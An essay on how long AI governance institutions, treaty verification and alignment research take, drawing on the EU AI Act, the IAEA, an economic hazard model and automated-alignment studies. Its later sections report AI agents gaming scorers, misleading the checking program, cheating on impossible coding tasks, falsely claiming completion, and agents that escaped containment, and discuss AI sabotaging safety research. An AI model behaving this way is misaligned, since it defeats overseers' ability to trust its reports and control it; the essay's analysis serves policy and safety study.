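The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, and two years later the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train. The whole process took five years and three months. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, so those rules took somewhat less time.

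The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are taking longer. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The last will apply more than seven years after the Act was proposed. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were not ready, although legislators had finished the Act's text in 2024.

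A single American state can move faster than 27 countries, but it also needs time to put a law into effect after the text is finished. Illinois signed a law in July 2026 creating a duty to audit AI developers, which starts in 2028, at least 17 months later.

Parts of a law may be impossible to apply for years after it passes. In 2022 the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later there is still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

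The institute was commenting on a proposed American framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would constrain developers only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Congress could provide that money before it agrees on any testing law.

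### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into existence in July 1957, three years and seven months after President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. It carried out its first inspections in the early 1960s. Its duties then grew under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, according to *The Scramble: getting in position to pace the frontier*, an online essay about how governments might slow AI development in an emergency.

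For decades, the IAEA's inspectors mostly checked the material and sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, though each country decides whether to accept it.

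If a safety plan only needs an agency to exist, the IAEA's history suggests a lead time of about four years. If it needs inspectors who can catch a state hiding its work, a better comparison is the 40 years from the IAEA's founding in 1957 to its adoption of stronger inspection rules in 1997. That figure probably overstates the time needed, because governments felt little urgency for most of the period. Once inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the agency took six years to agree on a remedy.

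### Fast institutions and what they lack

Governments can move much faster without passing a new law. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, that November. The institute hired technical staff from American developers. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a newsletter by the commentator tomsmilton. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so it depends on developers' cooperation, which they could withdraw.

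On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord did not need a vote in Congress, but it is voluntary, so no court can make a company keep to it.

Informal pressure can be faster still. The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A company can refuse such a request, and outsiders have no clear way to check whether the request was reasonable.

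Executive orders carry more authority, but the next president can revoke them. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, Winter and Bullock explain that the rule would have meant about five companies sending an email every few months. The government abandoned even this rule after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

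The table shows how long each institution took to get from the first public proposal to a legal basis, and from there to the start of enforcement or inspection.

| Institution | Proposal to legal basis | Legal basis to enforcement or inspection |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 years 3 months | 2 years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 3 years 3 months | 3 years 4 months to 4 years |
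| Illinois audit duty | Not counted here | At least 17 months |
| IAEA | 3 years 7 months | Several years |
| UK AI institute | Set up in 7 months without a statute | No enforcement powers |
| White House accord | Signed without a statute | No enforcement powers |

The institutions that were set up quickly saved time by skipping the legal text, so they have no power to compel anyone. That may work well for a body that gathers information, but it works poorly for one that has to stop a developer that wants to continue. After several AI agents had escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI said that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. He wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and a defined government response in place before the next major incident.

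### Checking an agreement on AI

An international agreement to slow AI development would need verification, a way for countries to check each other's compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, confirming that a country uses its declared AI chips as it claims and confirming that it has no secret data centers or hidden collections of chips. Nuclear inspectors also had to check both declared and hidden activity, and the case of Iraq showed that they were weak at detecting what was hidden.

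Some checks could begin almost at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Baker and colleagues add staff interviews, whistleblower programs and espionage, which need no new technology. Nobody knows how well these methods would work, because a government determined to cheat would choose loyal staff and involve few people.

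AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China need no futuristic technology to verify a slowdown, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. If that were not enough, countries could switch off their AI chips while inspectors watched, which is the fallback in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

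Comprehensive access is quick to set up but hard to agree to, because an inspector who sees a company's code or a military's data can remember it after leaving. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that computers can avoid this problem by running an agreed test on private data and revealing only the result. The UK institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this with existing technology. Harack thinks this version would be good enough for commercial models but might not withstand an attack by the United States or China. Better equipment could shorten the negotiations as well as improve the inspections, because governments would risk exposing fewer secrets.

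Such equipment takes longer to build. The table gives the main published estimates.

| Means of verification | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Counting chips, inspecting data centers, installing cameras | Possible immediately, if countries grant access |
| Secure processor and tamper-resistant case added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| New chips with stronger security, including time to spread | 2 to 5 years |
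| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
| Reliable checks on what data centers compute | Within 5 years of serious effort |

The last row comes from Harack and colleagues and the others from Scher and Thiergart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a longer timeline for new chips. It cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to four years for development, then four years before enough of the chips are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Plan A, a proposal described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), would allow about that long, since the United States and China would agree in 2029 and pause in 2035.

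The estimates for new chips differ mainly in how quickly they assume secure chips would replace insecure ones. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, growth alone would make three quarters of it less than two years old. The remaining quarter would still matter, because algorithms keep improving. On the trend that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a model that takes 80,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years. A group of old chips that inspectors could safely ignore at the start of an agreement might later be enough to train a model that violates it. Adding equipment to existing chips avoids this problem, provided that inspectors can find the chips.

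These estimates assume serious effort and, in Scher and Thiergart's case, strong political support. They also come from a small group of people. Scher, Aarne and Baker's co-author Miles Brundage all contributed to Harack's report, and Thiergart also leads the work on SL5. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that a cheating country could probably get around the hardware checks until researchers make substantial progress.

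Recent work gives some reason for optimism. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* first said that none of the measures needed to stop hidden training was obviously feasible at short notice. A later note by the same author calls them feasible and expects some prototypes within a few months. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips that records the data passing between them and recomputes samples of the work. Amodo makes this equipment, so it has an interest in its prospects. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a testbed that a government-funded team tries to break, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes. Even if the pilots succeed, moving from one rack to every large data center in two rival countries would take time.

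Inspectors also need to know what to look for once they have access. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an updated account of Scher and Thiergart's work, finds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Even with perfect hardware, a treaty banning models above some level of danger would be hard to enforce if nobody could measure that danger. A limit on the number of chips would be easier to check, though less closely related to the danger.

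### Governments that move more slowly than AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks these lead times are a central problem. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from a toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He welcomes recent moves towards regulation but worries that they are "at least a year out of step" with AI progress.

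He also defends having waited. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules written then could have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important risks. He writes from experience with Anthropic's own voluntary policies that, under a fixed list of safety requirements, 95 percent of the compliance effort can end up going to things that hardly matter. A law would be harder to correct than a voluntary policy. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, so that legislators would have better evidence later.

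Amodei now thinks there is enough evidence to justify binding rules. He wants independent testers to check large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. He would leave harsher measures until AI becomes more like nuclear material than an aircraft, but would start preparing for them now.

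This is close to the economists' case for keeping an option open, because it specifies what evidence would change the policy. But disclosure laws shorten only part of the lead time. They help legislators write a better law, but testers still have to be hired and the criteria for passing a test still have to be set. The United States still lacks the agency Amodei wants, so waiting for clear evidence meant that most of the work had not begun when the evidence arrived. Anthropic would be subject to the law and could bear its costs more easily than a small rival, so his proposals should be examined closely. But the EU's dates support his point about speed, whatever his motives.

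### Waiting for a crisis

Some people expect a crisis to make these lead times much shorter. Baker and colleagues point out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Cuban Missile Crisis led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. *The Scramble* describes a similar scenario for AI, in which a president suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence and calls the heads of the AI companies to the White House. Officials would then have two to four weeks to make an initial deal. That deal would give the government about three months to spend heavily on verification and negotiate something more durable.

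In the initial weeks, officials would use tools they already trusted, such as spies, satellites and inspectors. The author therefore wants people to prepare things that officials could use at once:

- inspection procedures, and records of where chips have gone
- satellite and heat monitoring of data centers
- a memo for the president on the size of the danger and of the American lead
- a negotiating position towards China, including what to do if talks fail
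- rules for ending the slowdown, and for deciding who approves the restart

On this view, advanced hardware could largely wait. Fewer than 100 people work full-time on monitoring and verification today, but the author would not be surprised if a crisis multiplied the money and talent by a hundred or a thousand.

The advice to prepare simple tools first is sound, but the case for leaving the hardware until later is weaker. Suppose a treaty normally takes five years and its verification hardware takes three. If both start together, the hardware causes no delay. But if a crisis cuts the negotiations to a month, the full system still takes three years because of the hardware. If engineers had already done two years of that work, only one year would remain. So the more a crisis speeds up diplomacy, the more valuable earlier work on hardware becomes.

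Extra money would shorten only some of this work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding equipment to existing chips would take at least a year, but the interim deal lasts only three months. Negotiators would have to extend it repeatedly and rely on ordinary inspections in the meantime. The essay's author guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to catch up with a country that had stopped, so the United States could not comfortably hold back alone for a year either.

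The aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis supports both sides. Ten months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been discussing a ban since 1958. The crisis helped them agree on a ban they could already verify, but it did not settle their dispute over inspections, so the treaty left out underground tests.

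A crisis can also produce bad rules. IFP warns that if serious harm from automated AI research starts to appear, an alarmed public may demand badly designed measures, such as a ban on AI data centers, which would also stop people from using new AI systems to solve other problems. It proposes building a fully verifiable data center and shared testbeds before that happens. Nobody can control how severe a crisis will be, yet a plan that relies on one needs it to be frightening enough to move governments and mild enough to leave them able to act.

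### Early institutions and wrong assumptions

The main objection to building institutions early is that they lock in their designers' assumptions. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home audio taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the $100 million threshold would have required another bill.

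The comparison is a little unfair to SB 1047, since the cost of a final training run leaves out earlier experiments. But it shows that a precise number in a statute can become outdated faster than legislators can replace it. The IAEA's early focus on declared sites also became outdated, though more slowly.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should build the capacity to regulate before they decide how to regulate. Their approach, which they call "radical optionality", includes reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, secure ways to share information, and rules that take effect only if a stated condition is met. An agency, not the legislature, would define "frontier model", so that it could update the definition quickly. They argue that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably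 be too late. They would spend almost without limit on this preparation, because they regard the cost to taxpayers as trivial compared with the stakes.

Winter and Bullock's distinction between capacity and rules fits the cases well. A tester who learns to evaluate cyber risks can work under many laws, while a fixed cost threshold is useful only under the law that sets it. But a government with capacity alone would be in roughly the same position as the UK institute, which can see a danger but can't order anyone to stop. For the full benefit, legislators would have to grant some powers in advance. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that giving officials broad authority over an important technology raises constitutional and democratic problems, and they would limit those powers and have Congress and the White House supervise them. Negotiating such limits could take years, so it belongs among the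 slow steps.

Repairing an imperfect institution can also be quicker than building a new one. When inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA already had trained staff, a legal basis and working relations with governments, and it needed a new agreement on access rather than a new agency. The risk that early decisions become hard to change is therefore a stronger argument against writing precise rules early than against hiring the people who would later enforce better rules.

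## How long alignment research takes

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

The episode shows that a published deadline does not protect the staff and computing power a project depends on. Leike said on leaving that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The episode does not show that four years was too short, because the team never got to use most of that time. The deadline was also not an estimate built up from a list of steps. The team meant to leave the later steps to AI, so nobody could have known how long those would take.

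Waiting to learn more is especially useful when a developer has to choose between alignment methods, but the longer the chosen method takes to develop, the less time the developer has to wait. That development time is the least known of all the lead times in a safety plan.

### No agreed finish line

Alignment researchers have no measurement that shows when their work is finished, whereas the builders of a shielded data center can measure the radio signals that leak out and stop adding shielding when the signals are weak enough. The direct test of alignment would be to give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, which nobody can do safely.

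*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers use indirect evidence about the system they care about, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes that read a model's internal workings. They then have to judge how much the results show about that system, and experts can reasonably disagree about that.

Scientists in other fields usually find their mistakes by building on them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The mistake lasted for decades but endangered nobody. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, point out that alignment researchers may not get the chance to find their mistakes this way, because a developer that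 wrongly believes its system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

Nobody can say which alignment results would be enough, so two researchers could agree about every experiment so far and still disagree by years about how long the remaining work will take.

### What extra people and computers can speed up

Some alignment research is easy to divide. One group can test a model for deception while another tests it for bias, and many groups can each try a different training method on small models. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work within a few months and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

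Other steps have to happen one after another. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps researchers gather evidence that the next generation is safe. Researchers can't use a generation for this work until it has been built and assessed. If there were six more generations and each assessment took four months, the assessments would take two years, however many researchers worked on them.

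Suppose a team needs five years to develop an alignment method, and it could divide four of those years of work among any number of people, but not the fifth. With ten times as many people, it would finish in 1.4 years. With a hundred times as many, it would still need slightly more than a year. Nobody has measured how much of alignment research can't be divided among more people.

The philosopher Toby Ord calls this property "serial depth" in his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. It is a reason to start early, though the one he is least sure about. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

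### A model with an unknown in the middle

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the time needed in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. (Gan is not the Gans who modelled AI adoption.) The model is based on hazard, the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control over AI if they have not already. If the hazards over a period add up to $H$, the probability of such a loss is $1-e^{-H}$, so a 75 percent probability means $H$ is about 1.386.

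The hazard at any moment is

$$\lambda = [h(F) + k(F)\dot{F}]\,e^{-S}.$$

$F$ is the capability of the best model, and $\dot{F}$ is how fast it is rising. Operating a model of capability $F$ creates a hazard $h(F)$ for as long as the model is in use. Moving to a stronger model adds a further hazard, $k(F)$ for each unit of capability gained. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. Adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves them both, and the reduction carries over to every later model.

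The central unknown is how quickly research adds to $S$. In Gan's main scenario, a developer that devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. Devoting all of it would multiply the computing power for safety by 20 but make learning only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns.

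The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. It ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. A regulator limits the total hazard from three companies to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each company. Without any new safety knowledge, just operating the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. The knowledge required is therefore

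$$S = \ln\frac{2.82}{0.0492} \approx 4.05,$$

which is about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power on safety research, $S$ grows by about 0.236 a month and each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The true minimum is higher, because a developer that spends everything on safety research has nothing left for building the model.

The regulator also wants to stay ahead of a foreign rival, so it allows at most 12 months of delay, or 30 months in total. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum rises to about 34 months and the regulator cannot keep both promises. It can keep both only if research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

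### Learning first and building later

Gan's way of keeping both promises is called "learn-then-replay". The developer devotes all its computing power to safety research for up to a year and does not improve its models. Then it follows its original development path, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the path takes one eighth of the total instead of half, and most of the rest can go to safety research.

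In the most cautious version, this works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan cannot say whether any policy would work.

But customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can be sure that research is at least as productive as assumed, a version with smaller losses is enough. The developer then learns for 7.5 months and customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, although they still lose about half of the value in the first two years. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be very valuable.

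The policy also depends on early lessons still applying to later models. If half of the safety knowledge becomes useless by the end, research has to be more productive than Gan assumes for the policy to work.

### Where the 17.2 months come from

The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, rather than measurements. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year a rival would need to catch up. It also judged that a strict safety regime, with outside assessors and a government limit on risk, would reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 40 percent.

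Gan treats that regime as a one-year pause and calculates that productivity would have to be 8.3 percent a month to make a year that useful. The figure of 2.9 months per halving therefore comes from the group's belief about a safety regime and Gan's assumptions about computing power, not from observing researchers halve a hazard.

Gan cites a forecasting group, Samotsvety, that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, much lower than 75 percent. The minimum productivity in the scenario would change with a different belief about how much a year of research helps, but not with a lower chance of catastrophe, because Gan would lower the limit on hazard in proportion.

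The 17.2 months are counted from when AI has automated software engineering, not from today. In the model, knowledge also grows steadily as long as someone pays for research. If alignment needs an idea nobody has had yet, research could go years without progress and then advance suddenly.

Extra time can also add risk. In Gan's scenario, if safety research produces nothing, slowing development by limiting the computing power used for it raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous model stays in use for longer.

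### Why later research may be worth more

The best argument for delay is that future researchers will know more and have better tools, including AI systems that do much of the research. Ord made the general case before such systems existed. He called people "nearsighted" about the future because a distant danger is hard to see clearly. Someone who works on the danger early may choose the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

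Ord thought early effort should go into finding the right direction, gaining skills and influence, and recruiting people who could do the specific research later. These are useful whichever danger turns out to matter. He also wanted some early research on particular risks, partly to learn whether they were credible.

The history of AI supports part of his argument. Alignment researchers in 2014 had no language models like today's to experiment on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that even in 2023 a pause would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

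Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. As the danger gets closer, the difficulty of foreseeing which research will help matters less, and the time needed for work that must be done in sequence matters more. Researchers who can already study models that cheat and deceive have much less reason to wait until they understand the problem better.

Gan's model gives a more exact condition. Suppose that a developer pauses for a short time, does safety research and then continues as before. Each month of pause reduces the total hazard by about

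$$mA - w,$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge gained in a month, $A$ is all the hazard still ahead and $w$ is the monthly hazard of keeping the present model in use. At the start of the scenario, with the usual safety budget, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. It falls over time, because less hazard remains to be reduced and the present model becomes more dangerous. After about 16 months it is negative, so a pause would do more harm than good.

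Waiting can still be right if stronger models make research more productive. A later pause is better when the extra protection it gives afterwards exceeds the protection lost during the delay plus any extra danger during the pause. The table shows Gan's results for a 12-month pause that moves the computing power used for development to safety research. Without the pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

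| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| 3 times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| 3 times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

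Even if research becomes three times as productive, starting at once is best unless early knowledge also fades. If both happen, waiting nine months gains only about three percentage points. Under the assumptions in the last row, with a hazard limit about three times as loose as the original, only a pause that begins between months 13.5 and 15.8 stays within the limit. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge, and a later one begins after the developer has already exceeded the limit.

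The gain may be much larger than threefold. Suppose that human researchers produce one unit of safety knowledge a month for nine months, and that AI then produces 20 units a month for the next three. A developer that skipped the first nine months of research would lose only 9 of the 69 units, or 13 percent. But if the AI turns out to be unusable for this work, a developer that started early will have 12 units after a year, compared with three for one that waited.

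### What automated researchers can already do

The strongest evidence for rapid automation comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They gave teams of AI agents ten known problems to fix in small language models, including deception, flattering agreement with the user, and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training.

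For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the new model on three to five tests, and the agents could see each other's results before trying again. They were not allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

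The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}.$$

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others.

The agents found improvements for all ten problems, and these carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20 percent. An agent cost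 about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not test an idea and improve it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so is probably partly due to luck. A fairer conclusion is that agents can search through many methods much more cheaply than people can. They did not seem to need human direction, since agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

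An early experiment on a much stronger model is more relevant to superintelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the Opus model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. A weaker AI can apparently help align a slightly stronger one, at least on the ten failures the researchers measured.

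The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, the agent reran an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to mislead the program that checked their proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents did not try hard to avoid detection, but that an agent more intent on high scores might.

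These results are good evidence that AI can speed up the parts of alignment research that are easy to divide and score, but much weaker evidence that it can speed up the rest. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each experiment takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment could improve more slowly than capability. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had already asked whether AI can help alignment researchers as much as it helps the people building its successors. If it cannot, faster research could still leave developers with less time than they need.

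### Someone has to check the results

The reply to the argument for delay is that automated researchers save time only if people can trust their work. An AI that secretly pursued its own goals could sabotage the research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the results could be catastrophically misleading even if no AI tried to deceive anyone.

Their argument depends on the difference between tasks with clear answers and tasks that need judgment. Researchers can check a mathematical proof or see whether a program runs. It is much harder to check whether an honesty test on one model reveals anything about a stronger one, and people may be systematically wrong about this. An AI trained on human approval will learn to produce work that people approve of, and its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they do not notice.

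Current models show signs of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of cases. People can still catch most such errors fairly easily. This may be harder when the task is to judge the safety of a system more capable than they are.

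Correct papers can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose researchers think a new model is equally likely to be safe or to be hiding a dangerous goal, and ten papers each halve the odds of danger. If the papers are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.1 percent. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they might count as only one paper, and the chance would be 33 percent. Papers by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and there may be too many papers for people to work out which ones do.

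Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons why an AI's errors would be harder to find, but they do not measure how much harder. The August study does not settle the question, because it was deliberately limited to problems that existing tests could score. Automated researchers may also turn out to be very good at finding each other's mistakes.

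People would still need a reason to believe them. One idea is to break a difficult judgment into smaller ones that people can check, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim until they reach a point that a human can decide. Some of the smaller questions would still need expert judgment, and existing methods do not deal well with pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions. Another idea is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that it does equally well on tasks they cannot, although nobody can directly confirm that it does.

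A developer may lose little by leaving the search for better training methods to later AI. But it needs a way to check automated research before it relies on the results, so it can't postpone work on checking for as long. That work can begin with present models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them, or testing whether AI helps non-experts judge work that experts have already assessed. In Ord's terms, this is closer to gaining a skill than to guessing at a solution, so nearsightedness (the difficulty of predicting which work will be useful later) is a weaker reason to put it off.

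### A year or two, or many years

Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use it to improve alignment and testing, operate more carefully and understand what happens inside models. In a second essay, from November 2026, he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and objects that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well.

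Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", though he gives no exact number. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he says he does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

So far, Anthropic has gained much less time than either of them wants. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve alignment, but continued smaller research projects. Lifland reports that, according to his group's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

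Amodei and Lifland disagree about how hard alignment is, but part of the gap between them comes from having different levels of safety in mind. A year or two might greatly reduce a risk without making it very small. Under Gan's assumptions, if a pause at the start of the scenario takes a year to reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, the same formula implies that it takes nearly two years to reach 20 percent and almost four to reach 5 percent. These figures are only as reliable as the judgments behind them, but if they are right, a developer that wants the risk down to 5 percent would have to start about two years earlier than one that would accept 20 percent.

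## Whether a plan is already due by the developers' own timelines

AI developers have published dates for some of the milestones that would need safeguards in place beforehand. Anyone can therefore compare the developers' preparations with the developers' own expectations, without first deciding whose forecast is right.

### The dates developers give

OpenAI has given the most precise date. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman set the goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave March 2028 as the date for systems that could do more advanced research than an intern, according to The Information.

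On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements and was making "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", which it describes as a system that works under human supervision. In June, Altman and Pachocki had put the goal more weakly, writing that AI systems might be doing a considerable part of the company's research alongside its staff by March 2028, according to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026).

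OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report on 18 November. In October, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the gain may come from researchers delegating different tasks. The researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas, but some who worked on its November successor had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Progress is fast, but an agent that fails at more than half of these short tasks is still far from being a researcher.

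Anthropic has not given a date for recursive self-improvement, but it wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Its dated claim is that, if the trend in task length holds, AI systems in 2027 "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks".

A month before that essay, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write it, gave about a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). He gave a 30 percent chance for 2027. His milestone is more demanding than OpenAI's because no human would be involved. He does not expect it sooner because AI research needs some creativity that AI systems have yet to show.

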